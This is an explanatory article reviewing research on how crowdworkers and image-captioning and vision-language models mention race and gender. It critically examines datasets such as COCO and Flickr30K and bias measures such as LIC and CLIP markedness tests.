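| Person pictured | Gender, US workers | Gender, Indian workers | Judgement, US workers | Judgement, Indian workers |
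|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 75% | 70% | 27% | 30% |
| White men | 75% | 74% | 21% | 23% |
| Black women | 75% | 62% | 25% | 28% |
| Black men | 72% | 67% | 16% | 18% |
| Latina women | 77% | 73% | 25% | 35% |
| Latino men | 81% | 71% | 20% | 30% |
| Asian women | 64% | 60% | 23% | 32% |
| Asian men | 74% | 67% | 21% | 21% |

Workers in both countries judged women of every race more often than men of the same race, by 2 to 11 percentage points. This consistency is some evidence of a gender difference, although both groups of workers saw the same portraits. Within each race, only the difference between Black women and Black men was statistically significant in the pooled data, partly because workers judged Black men less often than any other group. The scheme also counts "normal" as a judgement, so the figures cover more than looks. Workers commented on men's looks too. For example,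 the Indian workers' labels for one Asian man include "beautiful", "sexy" and "handsome".

How workers described women depended on the women's race. Workers mentioned gender less often for Asian women than for white women, white men, or Latino and Latina people, and more often labelled the shape of Asian women's features, with phrases such as "round face". American workers gave a shape label to 79% of Asian women and 70% of white women, and Indian workers to 81% and 60%. Workers also mentioned Asian women's race about as often as their gender. They had only ten labels to fill, so the extra attention to race and facial features may have left less room for gender.

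The worker's gender may also matter. Otterbacher and colleagues grouped judgements, personality traits and emotions as "abstract" labels, and compared how often white American men and women used them. White men used at least one such label in 82% of their descriptions of white women and 48% of their descriptions of white men. White women used one in 61% and 57%, respectively. This may mean that men speculate more about women, but the white men described only 286 images, across eight groups of people. Otterbacher and colleagues tested for a difference between white men and white women workers in each of the eight groups. Only the result for portraits of white women reached their significance threshold, and only barely, which is weak evidence of a difference.

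The evidence on hair colour and job roles consists of examples. The best known is the Flickr30K photograph of a man and a woman near two soap dispensers. One worker described "a blond girl and a bald man", which mentions both people's hair but uses a word for a child only for the woman. Another wrote of a "hot, blond girl" whose boss is criticising her. Two of the five captions use the phrase "her boss", a third describes a manager talking to an employee, and a fourth calls both people employees. Van Miltenburg argues that the captions suggest the man is more likely to be in charge.

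The phrase "her boss" also resembles the naming of athletes in ManyNames. In the caption about the "hot, blond girl", the worker identifies the woman by gender and looks but the man only by his supposed job. The caption does not say that the boss is a man, so a reader would have to assume it. The workers could have been right about his job if he wore a manager's badge. A single photograph is also not enough to establish how often workers assign the senior role to men.

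In *Pragmatic descriptions of perceptual stimuli*, van Miltenburg (2017) lists guesses that workers made in Flickr30K, including the assumption that women with children are mothers. But in an earlier paper, van Miltenburg wrote that workers commonly assume older people with children are parents, without limiting this to women. Showing that the assumption depends on gender would require comparing how often workers call a woman with a child "mother" and a man with a child "father".

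### Where men are the default

Workers often write that someone is a man, though they seldom write that someone is white. "A man" was the most common opening in van Miltenburg and colleagues' sample of English Flickr30K captions. In *ARO Flickr30K Order fmt*, an online copy of part of the dataset, all five workers who captioned a photograph of someone in glasses and an orange hat called him a man.

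In the COCO images from the first two rows of Bhargava's table, workers used a gendered word in about 92% of the captions for men and 94% of those for women. Both rates are inflated, because Bhargava could tell an image's gender only from its captions, and these rows include only images with a gendered word in at least four of their five captions. Still, the gap between the rates is much smaller than the gap for race. In the portraits, where nobody is playing a sport or doing a job, workers mentioned women's gender no more often than men's overall. A gender label came first in 56% of the American descriptions and 53% of the Indian ones.

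Captions in general therefore don't treat male as the default, though that description fits better when workers have a role noun available. Bhargava found that exactly one of the five workers chose a neutral word in 39% of the images of men and 31% of the images of women, a difference far too large to be chance. Bhargava interprets this to mean that workers are more explicit about gender when they see a woman. The ManyNames result suggests one reason, if some of the neutral words were role nouns like "snowboarder".

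Doubt about a person's gender could produce the same difference. If men in COCO more often wear helmets or appear at a distance, four workers might guess "man" while a fifth, more careful worker writes "person". The image would then count toward the 39% even though the neutral word had nothing to do with a male default. The difference was smaller for groups. In 49% of the images of several men and 42% of the images of several women, one of the five workers used a word like "people", and this difference was only marginally significant in Bhargava's test (p = 0.06).

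Treating male as the default affects captions in two opposite ways. When annotators describe a man with a role noun, they leave out his gender and expect readers to assume it, much as they leave out "white". When a figure's gender is unclear, they write "man" anyway. The first habit lowers the mention rate for men and the second adds male words to the captions, so the two can partly cancel out. A dataset could therefore have equal mention rates for women and men and still contain both habits.

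Annotators also tend to name men before women, a difference that mention rates don't measure. Among COCO captions that pair a male word with a female one, Bhargava found 3,153 with the male word first, as in "a man and a woman", and 385 with the female word first, so the man came first in 89% of these pairs. The order may not reflect how annotators saw the people in the picture, because English speakers learn "man and woman" as a set phrase.

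### Non-binary people

These studies provide no mention rate for non-binary people. Harrison and colleagues sorted athletes by whether workers called them men and boys or women and girls, and Zhao and colleagues offered "male", "female" and "unsure". The people in the Chicago Face Database had only two genders to choose from. Harrison and colleagues call their binary split a limitation and say that studying non-binary people would usually require new data.

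Neutral labels do not reliably indicate a person's gender identity. About 5% of the labels in the datasets that Harrison and colleagues used are neutral, such as "person", "human" or "child", but workers choose these words for many reasons, including a small figure, a young child or simple habit. The label "unsure" likewise describes what a worker could see. Workers occasionally made claims that nobody could confirm from the image, and Otterbacher and colleagues give "transgender", which appears among the labels for the portraits, as an example.

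More categories would help only partly, because annotators would still be judging appearance. *VisoGender* (2023), a dataset for testing how models match pronouns to people in images, records "perceived gender presentation" for this reason. Its annotators label each person as masculine or feminine from cues such as clothing, hair and facial features. The paper acknowledges that presentation lies on a spectrum and that the choice depends on the annotator's biases. If five workers all write "a man" for a non-binary person, Bhargava's method would record the person as a man with perfect agreement, and only asking the person would reveal the error.

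## What models trained on these captions learned

Until about 2022, researchers built most captioning systems only to write captions and trained them largely on COCO. General vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, have since replaced them. Findings about the older systems are now historical, but they still help show how a habit passes from people to a machine, because researchers knew which captions most of those systems had learned from.

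The older models almost never mentioned race. They usually mentioned gender, and one well-studied early model described about a third of women as men. Both results depend partly on how a model turns its learned probabilities into a single sentence.

### From word frequencies to a caption

A captioning system consists of two connected models, as Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*. A computer vision model converts the image into numerical features, and a language model writes the caption one word at a time, based on these features and the words it has already written.

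In training, the system receives an image and the beginning of a human caption, and it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the system to make the human's actual next word more probable. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, give the standard formula for the quantity that training minimises, known as the cross-entropy loss:

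L = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₀, …, wₜ₋₁, I)

Here I is the image, wₜ is the human's word at position t, and N is the number of captions processed together. The loss is large when the system gives a low probability to the human's word.

Minimising this loss pushes the model to match the frequencies in its training data. Suppose that, for a certain kind of image, workers write "black baby" in 4% of captions and just "baby" in the other 96%. If the model gives "black" a probability of p, its average loss at that point is −0.04 log p − 0.96 log(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.04. A perfectly trained model therefore learns to mention race at the same rate as the workers.

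What the model writes also depends on its decoding method, the rule for choosing words from the probabilities. If it always takes the likeliest word, it writes "baby" every time and never mentions race. If it samples, choosing words at random in proportion to their probabilities, it writes "black baby" about 4% of the time. If 60% of the human captions said "black baby" instead, a model that samples would write it about 60% of the time, and one that always takes the likeliest word would write it every time. Always taking the likeliest word can thus remove wording that few workers used and make the majority's wording universal. Many systems used beam search, which keeps several partial captions and finally picks one of the most probable. This also tends to drop wording that few workers used.

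Decoding, the way a model picks each word, also changes the mention gap. A model that learned the low rates in the Flickr30K baby captions and always chose the most likely word would never mention race. This would close the gap, but listeners would not learn anyone's race. In a hypothetical dataset whose captions mentioned race for 60% of Black babies and 5% of white babies, a model that chose words the same way would mention race for every Black baby and no white baby, widening the gap from 55 to 100 percentage points.

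Real images are less uniform than this. Even if workers mention race only 4% of the time on average, there may be a few pictures for which most of them would mention it, perhaps because of traditional dress. If a model can recognise such pictures, its captions will mention race only for those.

A model that always picks the most probable word can also pick one that most captions don't use. This matters most for gender, since a caption needs some noun for the person. Suppose workers call a distant skier "man" in 40% of captions, "person" in 25%, "skier" in 20% and "woman" in 15%. The model will write "man" every time, although 60% of the captions use another word. The same rule that makes a model leave out a rare adjective for race can therefore make it consistently state a gender that workers were unsure about.

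Wang and colleagues report that models trained to maximise likelihood write less varied captions than people. Many different images may get the same generic caption, such as "A person playing tennis".

### Race words in model captions

Zhao and colleagues trained six captioning models on COCO and searched their output for racial descriptors. Three (FC, Att2in and DiscCap) were older designs, and three (Transformer, AoANet and Oscar) used the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The model named Transformer produced two racial descriptors, along with 12 that the researchers classed as cultural. The other five models produced no racial descriptors. In their introduction, the researchers write that "newer transformer-based models" in general learn racial descriptors, but their results show this for only one of the three.

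The workers rarely mentioned race, doing so at rates of 0.54% for people who appear Black and 0.03% for people who appear white. Zhao and colleagues analysed 10,969 images for race, about 1,100 of them showing darker-skinned people. A model that copied the workers' rates would have mentioned race in about nine of the 10,969 captions. Five models are unlikely to have produced none by chance, but the difference is only a handful of captions per model.

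Zhao and colleagues argue that rarity cannot fully explain why AoANet's captions omit words like "Japanese". That word occurs 69 times in the training captions and never in the model's output, whereas "soaked" occurs 61 times in training and six times in the output. "Uncooked" occurs 88 times in training and twice in the output.

The decoding example suggests why models use some rare words but not others that are equally rare. A model will still use a word if it is the most likely choice for some recognisable kind of picture, even a rare kind. Most workers may well write "soaked" when they see someone dripping wet, while "Japanese" may be a minority choice for every kind of picture. Zhao and colleagues did not vary the decoding method, so their results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. At the workers' rate, a model would use "Japanese" only about twice in 10,969 captions,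 so its absence alone would not be very surprising. The absence of every word on the list from five models' captions is stronger evidence.

DiscCap never produced a race word, which is more puzzling because its training includes an extra term that rewards captions for distinguishing an image from others. A race word could sometimes help with that.

In 10 of the 14 images where Transformer used a racial or cultural descriptor, none of the human captions contained one. One of the model's captions describes "a group of indians" where a worker had written about people watching a horse and carriage. Another mentions a "mexican restaurant" in a picture of a farmers' market. Zhao and colleagues judged both descriptors wrong. They worry that models may attach such words to people or places because of accidental associations in the training data.

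A descriptor may still be correct when none of the human captions include it. At the workers' mention rate, all five captions would omit a Black person's race about 97% of the time. Some cultural descriptors also describe places rather than people, as with the restaurant and a street with "asian businesses". The 14 captions are therefore a poor basis for a mention rate, but they show that a model can add a group label that no worker used.

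van Miltenburg (2020), in *How do image description systems describe people?*, examined nine other systems, whose developers had published them in 2016 and 2017. All had learned from COCO's training captions, and each had captioned the 40,504 validation images. Van Miltenburg extended the grammar of labels for people that he and his colleagues had built from human captions, and used it to sort the systems' modifiers into 40 categories.

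Only one system used a modifier from the ethnicity category, and only for Asian people, as in "an asian boy". Two systems mentioned hair colour, and only for women. Three systems used modifiers for attractiveness, almost exclusively for women and children. The one possible exception was "a pretty young man", where "pretty" may mean "fairly".

The results on race depend on how the grammar categorises words. Skin colour is a separate category, with examples such as "a white baby", "a white tennis player" and "a dark woman". If these phrases refer to skin, two systems sometimes described people as white. But a "white tennis player" may be someone in white clothes, and the same list includes "a yellow lifeguard". Van Miltenburg warns that the grammar does not distinguish between word senses, and calls the statistics preliminary. He also did not check whether the labels were accurate or count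 how many people of each group were in the images, so the study gives no mention rates.

All the words for ethnicity, skin colour and hair colour came from two systems trained with an unusual method called adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish machine captions from human ones and the captioning model learns to write captions that the second network mistakes for human. The second network can easily detect a model that always writes the safest sentence. *Speaking the Same Language* (2017) presents one of the two systems and reports that its captions were closer to human captions in word use and variety than a standard model's, with similar accuracy.

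In van Miltenburg's study, the two adversarial systems used 13 and 10 categories of modifier, while the other seven used between three and five. The adversarial systems used about as many modifiers overall, averaging 0.12 and 0.13 per label, within the others' range of 0.08 to 0.14. This suggests that most systems left out race words partly because of how developers trained them to choose words, and that more human-like variety can bring back the human habit of marking some groups.

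### Captions for matched photographs

Zhao and colleagues also ran their test for indirect differences on the models' captions, using the same paired photographs of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people as for the human captions. To make the pairs, they hid the people, matched the remaining scenes with a vision model, and kept the most similar 40% of the pairs, or 876 images. A classifier given only these scenes could not distinguish the two groups.

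The researchers scored the caption classifiers by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the classifier's threshold changes. AUC is the chance, as a percentage, that the classifier can tell which caption is which when given one from each group, so 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation.

The vocabulary test again used 100 common words, excluding race words. The meaning test converted each whole caption into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The table gives the AUC scores with their 95% intervals.

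| Captions by | Vocabulary | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 61.8 ± 3.8 | 68.9 ± 3.5 |
| FC | 65.9 ± 4.2 | 55.8 ± 5.7 |
| Att2in | 62.8 ± 1.5 | 55.3 ± 2.5 |
| DiscCap | 63.0 ± 3.2 | 52.2 ± 2.8 |
| Transformer | 66.0 ± 1.4 | 54.2 ± 3.1 |
| AoANet | 68.0 ± 1.8 | 56.3 ± 3.0 |
| Oscar | 64.4 ± 2.8 | 54.0 ± 2.6 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that bias appears to be increasing as captioning models advance. The vocabulary scores support this only slightly. They average 66.1 for the three newer models and 63.9 for the three older ones, but FC, the simplest model, scores about the same as Transformer and higher than Oscar. Most of the intervals overlap. Only AoANet's interval lies entirely above that of the human captions, by less than a percentage point.

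The intervals also measure different things. For the human captions, the researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, so the interval shows how much the score depends on which images they used. For the models, they trained each design five times and measured the spread between runs. The models' intervals therefore leave out the uncertainty from testing on only 176 images, so AoANet's lead over the human captions is less certain than it looks.

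On the meaning test, however, every model's captions revealed less about skin tone than the human captions did, and the newer models scored about the same on average as the older ones (54.8 and 54.4). The researchers left race words in for this test, but workers used them too rarely to account for most of the difference. Human captions were also slightly more positive for lighter-skinned people. This difference was smaller in every model's captions, largely because the models wrote more neutrally.

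As with the human captions, the words that contributed most to the models' vocabulary scores show little sign of being coded references to race. In AoANet's captions, "green", "road" and "sink" most strongly predicted darker skin, and "bathroom" and "tree" lighter skin. "Umbrella" predicted darker skin in three models' captions, as it had in the human ones. If the matched photographs of the two groups still differed in how many umbrellas they showed, a captioner that mentioned umbrellas more consistently would make the groups easier to tell apart without treating anyone differently.

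A test of caption quality on the full set of images gives better evidence for a trend. CIDEr, a standard score for how closely a caption's wording matches the human captions, was on average 2.7 points higher for images of lighter-skinned people in the newer models and 0.8 points higher in the older ones. But Att2in, an older model, had a larger difference than AoANet, a newer one. These differences are small, since the models' overall scores ranged from 71 to 120, and no model showed a clear difference on a measure of whether captions identify the right objects and attributes. The results support at most a small increase in unequal wording and do not show that newer models are more likely to mark race.

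### Women described as men

The models made errors about gender far more often than they mentioned race. Burns and colleagues further trained Show and Tell, an early neural captioning model, on COCO images of men and women. They labelled an image "woman" if at least one of its human-written captions contained that word and none contained "man", and used the reverse rule for "man". The resulting set had about three times as many images of men as of women. The table shows what the model wrote for the test images.

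| Word used for the person | Images of women | Images of men |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gender | 46.3% | 75.1% |
| Wrong gender | 34.1% | 4.2% |
| No gendered word | 19.6% | 20.7% |

The model named a gender for about 80% of women and 79% of men, but this small mention gap did not reflect its strong tendency to default to male words. It was eight times as likely to get a woman's gender wrong as a man's. When it used a gendered word for a woman, that word was wrong about 42% of the time.

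Labels taken from captions exaggerate this imbalance somewhat. Workers often guessed the gender of people they couldn't see clearly. If a model answers "man" for every such person, its answer counts as correct when the worker also guessed "man" and as an error when the worker guessed "woman", although the image supports neither answer. Still, the model used male words for a large share of the people workers called women.

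The larger number of men in the training images does not fully explain the errors. Burns and colleagues also trained a version on data in which images of women and men appeared equally often, and it still misgendered 33.8% of the women. They suggest that equal totals do not balance the combinations of gender and object. For example, a training set can contain as many women as men but very few women on motorcycles.

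The objects in a picture did affect the model's choice of words. Among captions that mentioned a person and a motorcycle, 40% of the human ones used a male word, compared with 81% of the model's. Among those that mentioned a person and an umbrella, 40% of the human captions used a female word, compared with 64% of the model's. The rest of the human captions used neutral words or words for the other gender, so the model replaced some of that variety with the most common gender for each object. This resembles the skier example, in which a word used by 40% of workers is chosen over several less common alternatives.

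Kitchen scenes were an exception to the pattern of exaggerated stereotypes. Human captions of these scenes included 0.95 with female words for each one with male words, while the model's captions included only 0.59. If the model had simply exaggerated the link between women and kitchens, the ratio would have risen. The overall majority of men in the data seems to have mattered more when the setting didn't clearly favor either gender.

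Burns and colleagues also tested which parts of an image influenced the gendered word. They covered one small area at a time and measured how much less probable "man" or "woman" became. The area with the largest effect lay on the person in only 43% of cases, compared with 21% for an area chosen at random. In another test, they blanked out the people, leaving only their outlines and surroundings. The standard model then used male words at least 3.5 times as often as female ones.

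Later models made far fewer errors of this kind. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, found that a version of Show and Tell (which they call NIC) used the wrong gender in 14.3% of cases and Oscar in 1.4%. COCO's images show about 2.25 men for every woman, and seven of the nine models tested produced a lower ratio of male to female captions. By 2022, then, the better models rarely called women men and did not overstate the proportion of men. Hirota and colleagues did not report errors for women and men separately, so most of the remaining errors could still have been in captions of women.

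### Gender and skin tone in the rest of the caption

A caption that correctly calls someone a woman can still add a stereotyped detail that isn't in the picture. Hirota and colleagues designed a measure called LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning) to detect whether models add stereotyping beyond what the human captions already contain.

They first replace words such as "woman" and "he" with a neutral marker. A classifier then predicts the person's gender from the remaining words. In one example, a caption about someone "in a white dress holding an umbrella" receives a high score for female. Each correct prediction earns the classifier's confidence in it, each wrong one earns zero, and the average, multiplied by 100, is the score for that set of captions. LIC is the score for a model's captions minus the score for human captions of the same images:

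LIC = LIC(model) − LIC(human)

If captions gave no clue to gender, a classifier with 50% confidence would be right half the time on a balanced test set, for a score of 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25. Human captions scored between 38 and 40, so they revealed a good deal about gender even with the gendered words removed. Captions from the nine models scored between 43 and 51. The table compares the resulting LIC values with the rate of wrong gender words. NIC+ is NIC with the additional training on images of men and women, and Equalizer is NIC+ with a training method that Burns and colleagues designed to make gender words depend on the person rather than the surroundings.

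| Model | Wrong gender | LIC for gender | LIC for skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 14.3% | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| SAT | 7.3% | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| FC | 10.1% | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Att2in | 4.1% | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| UpDn | 3.7% | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Transformer | 3.6% | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Oscar | 1.4% | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| NIC+ | 12.9% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Equalizer | 7.7% | 11.8 | 7.2 |

Hirota and colleagues conclude that all nine models amplify gender bias. Some models with few gender errors, such as Oscar, still had high LIC values. Equalizer cut the gender error rate of NIC+ from 12.9% to 7.7% but raised its LIC from 7.2 to 11.8. The researchers suggest that training Equalizer to predict gender correctly also made it produce other words strongly associated with that gender.

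Whether all nine models amplify bias depends on which language model the classifier uses. With a fine-tuned BERT, NIC's LIC was −0.8 and SAT's was 0.3, so neither showed clear amplification. Transformer, UpDn and Oscar still scored between 4.7 and 5.9. Equalizer had the highest value with every language model that Hirota and colleagues tried, so its increase is one of their firmer results.

The treatment of vocabulary probably inflates LIC as well. People use more varied words than captioning models do, so Hirota and colleagues substituted a single placeholder for every word in the human captions that a model never used. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, point out that "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" become identical if a model uses neither "tire" nor "diaper". The human captions then seem to reveal less about gender than they do.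 When Nair and colleagues instead substituted the closest word in the model's vocabulary, the human scores rose by 4% to 6% on average. The same increase in Hirota and colleagues' human scores would lower LIC by about two points. Most of the gender values would remain well above zero, but NIC's would shrink by about half.

A larger problem is that LIC can count accurate captions as biased. Hirota and colleagues hypothesize that unbiased captions describe demographic groups without any differences, but COCO's images show men and women doing different things, so accurate captions would also differ. Suppose that most skateboarders in the images are men and that 60% of workers mention the skateboard. A model that always mentions it makes gender easier to predict and raises LIC, even though each caption is true and the model would describe a female skateboarder in the same way. LIC shows that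 gender is easier to predict from the models' captions than from the workers', but some of that difference may come from the models' consistency rather than stereotypes.

Hirota and colleagues tried to locate the source by hiding parts of the images. When they hid both the person and the object most strongly linked to gender, Oscar's score fell from 48.5 to 39.0, still well above 25. They attribute much of the remainder to the language model. But the rest of the scene was still visible, and a beach or a baseball field can also indicate who is likely to be there. Hiding only the person lowered the score by 8.8 points and hiding only the object lowered it by 2.3, so the person's appearance influenced the other words in the caption more than that object did.

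For skin tone, all nine models again had positive LIC values, averaging 6.8 compared with 7.9 for gender. The models used almost no race words, so these values barely measure the use of such words. The values also seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' meaning test, in which model captions revealed less about skin tone than human captions did. Both teams used the same skin-tone labels, but only Zhao and colleagues matched the scenes. In COCO as a whole, lighter-skinned people appear more often with indoor objects and darker-skinned people with outdoor ones. A model that describes the setting consistently could therefore have a positive LIC value without describing people differently because of their skin. The positive values are weak evidence that the models amplified racial bias.

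LIC also can't show whether a model writes "woman" because it detects an umbrella or adds an umbrella because it detects a woman. Nair and colleagues developed a measure that separates these two effects and applied it to 13 models. In eight of the ten models trained on COCO, and in none of the other three, objects influenced the choice of gender more strongly than in COCO's human captions. This agrees with the motorcycle and umbrella results, in which the model tended to choose the gender that usually accompanied an object.

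Nair and colleagues also measured how much a person's gender influenced which objects a caption mentioned, and found less influence in all 13 models' captions than in the human ones. This seems to contradict the results from LIC, which also starts from captions with the gender words removed, probably because Nair and colleagues adjust the classifier's accuracy for how often the captions mention each object. They also use an object word to stand in for the whole caption, and acknowledge that this can distort the result if other words carry information about gender. Whether a model amplified or reduced this part of the bias therefore depends on how it is defined. The opposite tendency, to infer gender from objects, appears in both the direct word counts and the newer measure.

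## How today's vision-language models mention race and gender

Captioning models from a few years ago almost never used a race word. Today's VLMs write much longer descriptions, and several that researchers have tested mention race prominently for Black and Asian people and far less often for white people. They rarely call a woman a man in clear photographs, but when a worker's gender is unclear from the picture, they strongly favor "male", even for hairdressers and babysitters.

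The source of these patterns is harder to trace in VLMs than in the older models, which learned from COCO, because a VLM goes through several rounds of training on different material.

### Four places to learn the habit

A VLM needs an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers. Developers often take the encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and text from the web, or from a similar system. Much of the text that accompanies web images is alt text, so the way website owners describe people can shape the encoder.

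The developers then connect the encoder to a language model and train the combined model on images with captions. Other models now write many of these captions, because paying people to write long, detailed ones is expensive. Finally, in instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. Some of those answers may follow rules about sensitive traits, such as declining to guess someone's religion.

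Vision-language models could pick up unequal mention from alt text, the encoder, machine-written captions or instruction tuning, though instruction tuning could also remove it. Only the encoder has been tested directly for markedness. The main audits of alt text and machine-written captions measured other biases, mostly about gender, and the evidence on instruction tuning comes from the questions that models refuse to answer.

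### Alt text

LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million images and their accompanying text, taken from a crawl of the web. Developers have used it to train image generators and versions of CLIP. Unlike COCO's workers, the people who wrote the text in LAION-400M had readers in mind. A stock photo company, for example, has a reason to write "Asian businesswoman" because customers search for such phrases.

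Measuring how often alt text mentions race or gender requires labels that do not depend on the text. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) produced such labels automatically in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They ran a person detector over the images, removed people too small to judge, and kept 199,931,986 people in 107,545,236 images. Three VLMs labelled samples of these people by perceived gender and race. The researchers then trained classifiers, mainly on the cases where all three VLMs agreed, and used the classifiers to label everyone else.

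Two people checked 648 of the images. On race, the classifier agreed with them about as much as they agreed with each other (0.64 and 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the task itself is uncertain, and disagreement was high over who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern.

Girrbach and colleagues found that men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related or negative content more often than expected. They also predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two models trained on the data, CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion, using a linear formula based on how often women and men appeared with particular kinds of text. This is good evidence that models learn gender associations from web text, although a correlation cannot prove that the text caused all of the bias it predicts.

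These results concern which topics accompany different groups, not how often the text names a group. Text can link Black people with crime without using the word "Black", or name everyone's race without any negative association. Calculating a mention rate would require counting the race words used for people in each group and dividing by the number of people in that group, which the new labels provide.

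Such a count could produce mention rates that are too high, because of how Girrbach and colleagues trained the race classifier. They found examples of each group by searching the alt text for related countries and other terms. If website owners name race mostly for people in traditional dress, the classifier may have learned to recognise those people best. Its labels would then overrepresent people whose race the text mentions.

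### Does "a person" fit better than "a white person"?

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each converts its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts the networks so that an image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the embedding of the text paired with it, and away from those of other texts. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings align, so a user can give CLIP a photograph and several phrases and see which phrase fits best.

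The markedness test uses two phrases that differ only in a race word. For a white face, the phrases might be "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person". Both are true, and the second is more specific. If the plain phrase still fits better, CLIP has learned to associate such faces with text that leaves race out. For a group g, the result is the share of faces for which the plain phrase wins:

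U(g) = P(cos(image, plain phrase) > cos(image, phrase naming g) | person perceived as g)

A high U corresponds to a low mention rate. Wolfe and Caliskan first applied this approach to CLIP in 2022. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026), they found that CLIP tended to match white and male faces with the unmarked word "person" and to mark race or gender for others.

A later test had more mixed results. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on two collections of real photographs, FairFace and UTKFace, and on CausalFace, a set of synthetic faces that differ only in chosen attributes. CLIP matched 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces in the three collections, respectively, more closely to a phrase that didn't name race than to one that did. It matched Black and Asian faces more closely to the phrase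 that named race.

The relevant comparison is whether the plain phrase fits better more often for white faces than for others, and by how much. Half is an arbitrary threshold, because adding any accurate word to a phrase may improve its fit, by an amount that depends on the word and the rest of the phrase. These figures hardly show that CLIP usually leaves white people unmarked, since white faces split almost evenly between the two phrases in two collections, and the phrase with "white" fitted about two thirds of them better in the other. The contrast with other faces supports markedness most clearly in the two collections where the plain phrase fitted more than half of the white faces better. In the collection where it did so for only a third, the gap could be small even if Black and Asian faces tended to fit the specific phrase better.

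The word "white" might also fit poorly because it describes many other things, such as shirts and walls, but this ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. "Black" is just as common a colour word, and CLIP still gave the phrase that used it the higher score for Black faces.

The test also has to compare two phrases for the same face, because the similarity score for one phrase partly reflects how well any phrase about a photographed person fits that face. Comparing it with the score for a second phrase largely cancels this out. On the synthetic faces, Hausladen and colleagues found that neutral phrases such as "a photo of a person" had the highest similarity to Asian women and the lowest to Black men. This does not by itself show that CLIP's default person is an Asian woman.

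OpenAI's original paper on CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), helps show where the asymmetry arises. It reports how accurately CLIP classified FairFace photographs by two methods. In the zero-shot method, CLIP picks the best-fitting label from a list of words. In the linear probe, a simple classifier learns from labelled faces to predict the label from the image features alone.

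| Method | Race, white faces | Race, non-white faces | Gender, white faces | Gender, non-white faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 58.3% | 91.3% | 95.9% | 97.2% |
| Linear probe | 93.4% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 97.7% |

The linear probe identified white and non-white faces about equally well from CLIP's image features. When the images were matched to text instead, accuracy fell by 35 percentage points for white faces and by less than two for the others. The features therefore contain the information that a face is white, but matching them to text often fails to recover it. This would be expected if white people are seldom described as white in web text. Accuracy for gender showed no comparable drop, which fits the fact that "white" is an optional adjective while "man" and "woman" are ordinary nouns.

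The low figure may have other causes. People disagree about the boundaries between white, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, and the linear probe had the advantage of learning FairFace's boundaries from its labels. The paper also groups six categories as non-white. If it counted any of those six labels as correct for a non-white face, the zero-shot task was easier for that group.

A VLM built on CLIP normally uses only CLIP's image encoder and generates text with a separate language model. CLIP's results show that training on web text can produce a white default, but a VLM does not necessarily acquire it through the image encoder. The linear probe suggests that the encoder provides enough information for a VLM to describe a white person as white, so whether it does depends largely on the captions and answers in its later training.

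### Captions written by machines

*From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) examines three methods of producing richer captions for COCO's images. ShareGPT4V uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision to describe each image at length. FuseCap runs several vision models, including an object detector, and has ChatGPT combine their output with the original caption. CapsFusion has ChatGPT merge the original caption with one from BLIP, a captioning model.

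The difference in style is large. A COCO worker described a girl sitting at a table set with sandwiches and milk. The ShareGPT4V caption for the same picture is a long paragraph that also mentions a man on a couch in the background, whose presence "suggests a family setting". Hirota and colleagues use this caption to illustrate invented content and mentions of gender that the image does not support.

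They then trained BLIP separately on each set of captions and scored both the training captions and the resulting models' captions. The table includes the share of visible objects that the captions mentioned. It also includes LIC, which is higher when a person's gender is easier to predict from the rest of the caption. Recall disparity is the difference between how often captions mention an object in pictures of men and in pictures of women, averaged across types of object.

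| Captions | Length in tokens | Objects mentioned | Wrong gender | LIC | Recall disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 11.3 | 42.6% | 0% | 0 | 7.0 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 44.6% | 1.4% | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 59.4% | 3.2% | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 61.7% | 2.5% | 17.4 | 24.9 |
| Model trained on COCO | 10.9 | 45.7% | 3.1% | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Model trained on CapsFusion | 15.3 | 48.0% | 4.2% | 6.3 | 8.8 |
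| Model trained on FuseCap | 42.0 | 56.9% | 4.8% | 17.3 | 16.3 |
| Model trained on ShareGPT4V | 153.8 | 56.3% | 3.4% | 14.3 | 30.5 |

Hirota and colleagues conclude that more descriptive captions carry more gender bias and that models trained on them amplify it by 30.9% on average. The evidence is stronger for some measures than others. Gender errors rose only slightly, from 3.1% for the model trained on COCO to between 3.4% and 4.8% for the other models. The ShareGPT4V model had a lower LIC than its training captions, so it did not amplify that form of bias.

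Accurate details can also raise LIC, and a 166-token description has room for many more details. The researchers report an almost perfect correlation between LIC and the share of objects mentioned (R² = 0.99), but it is based on four sets of captions. Two sets have low values on both measures and two have high values, so a high R² is not surprising.

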